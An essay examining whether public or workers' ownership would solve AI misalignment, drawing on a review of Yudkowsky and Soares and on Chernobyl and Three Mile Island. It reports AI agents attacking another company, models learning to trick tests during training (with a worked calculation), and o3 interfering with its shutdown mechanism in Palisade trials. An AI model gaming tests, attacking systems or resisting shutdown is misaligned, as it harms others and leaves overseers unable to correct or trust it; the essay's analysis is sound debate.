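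Profit doesn't explain why the agents attacked another company. When Uber's algorithm takes a larger share of the fare, the gain goes to the owner, who set the algorithm's purpose. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack, which delayed its work by weeks. The immediate cause was how the agents had learned to pursue a score. Dillow's claim that AI only appears to be in control, while its owners actually are, fits Uber much better than this case.

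A Marxist could answer that OpenAI was careless and that its owners are responsible for that carelessness. That is a fair judgement, just as we blame a mine owner for an explosion if he saved money on ventilation. But preventing the next explosion also takes some knowledge of gas, and ventilation has no obvious equivalent for AI agents. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

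### Would a different owner have more control?

If a government or a cooperative took over OpenAI and kept its staff and methods, the developers would still want its models to write programs that work. They couldn't read every program, so they would reward those that pass a set of tests. Programs that pass usually work, but one that tricks the tests earns the same reward, so training makes both kinds of program more common.

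The problem is clearest when the task is impossible. Suppose the model starts out admitting failure 99% of the time and tricking the test 1% of the time. A successful trick earns a reward of 1, and *β* is again 0.2. Training raises the weight of the tricks from 0.01 to 1.48, while the weight of the honest admissions stays at 0.99, so the trained model cheats 60% of the time. Real training is messier, and developers look for cheating and penalise what they find, but a model can still learn the tricks they miss. The calculation is the same whoever owns the model, so public ownership does not by itself give anyone control over it.

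The left usually replies that a new owner could change the pace, secrecy and purpose of development. The same formula partly supports this reply. If the developers raise *β* to 1, the model cheats on impossible tasks less than 3% of the time. But on the problem it used to solve one time in ten, it now succeeds only 23% of the time instead of 94%. A company with close rivals would find the 94% hard to give up. An owner without rivals could accept the lower success rate, or spend another year on better tests. It could also choose not to train agents to break into software at all. Ownership therefore affects how much misalignment people risk, but changing the owner doesn't remove the cause.

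### A Marxist review of the technical case

Workers Power's *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies* is unusual among Marxist writing on AI because it takes the technical argument seriously. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The review explains that developers understand how they train a model but not what its billions of numbers represent. It also accepts that a capable system would resist a shutdown and calls the book's case compelling.

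As evidence, it says that OpenAI's model o3 disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. In those trials, run by the independent group Palisade Research, nobody had told the model to allow the shutdown. When the instructions did tell it to, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 trials, which is a bad result for an explicit order.

This explanation does not mention owners. Yet the review concludes that overthrowing capitalism would let people use AI safely, and it attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the view that alignment is impossible while capitalists monopolise AI. The warning it quotes from them is about "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", which would include a socialist government. The review says the problem might be solved if developers crafted models deliberately instead of growing them through training. Its argument would be consistent if it added that a planned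 economy could pause AI development until someone knew how to do this. The review never quite says so, and it predicts that AI will give a huge boost to socialist planning.

The review is more persuasive about politics. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would put powerful computers under supervision and allow attacks on the data centres of countries that refuse to join. The review objects that this could justify wars by the great powers. But a socialist country that stopped its own AI programme would also have to decide what to do about countries that carried on.

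### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

The review mentions Chernobyl only in passing, as an example of difficult engineering, but the disaster is a good test of what ownership changes. The reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 belonged to the Soviet state and had no shareholders. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering control rods into the core, but the rods had graphite sections attached, so lowering them from near the top could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom, whoever owned the reactor. During a badly run safety test, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which probably helped to cause the surge that destroyed the reactor.

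State ownership didn't prevent haste or secrecy at Chernobyl, though it should have helped with both. Production targets and official secrecy had effects there that competition might have had elsewhere. Engineers had noticed the effect of the control rods at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers informed other plants and proposed changes, but nobody made them in time, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous the effect could be. Managers had put the Chernobyl reactor into service that December without successfully completing the test that operators were still attempting in 1986. On the day of the accident, a grid controller in Kyiv who wanted more electricity delayed the test by about nine hours, which left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it.

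A private company owned the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half the core melted in 1979. A valve had stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached them. Under both systems, people who knew about a fault failed to tell the people running the machine. Chernobyl did far more harm, largely because it lacked the strong containment building that American regulators required.

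Workers Power, from the Trotskyist tradition, could fairly answer that a bureaucracy ran the Soviet Union and workers controlled nothing. It wants workers and campaigners, including Yudkowsky's institute, to hold an inquiry into AI and open the companies' books. Open records might well have helped at Chernobyl, since operators who knew what had happened in Lithuania could have refused to continue with so many control rods raised. Open records would help with AI too. Anthropic justified its cuts to METR's November report by saying the information could speed up other developers, a reason that would matter less to an owner without rivals.

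But in 1983 the engineers had already measured the fault, whereas nobody can yet tell from a model's billions of numbers how it will behave in a new situation. A workers' committee that went through OpenAI's files in June 2026 might have found warnings, because Wijk and colleagues mention earlier incidents during training. It would still have needed researchers to work out what those incidents meant for the next test, and the power to postpone the test until they had.
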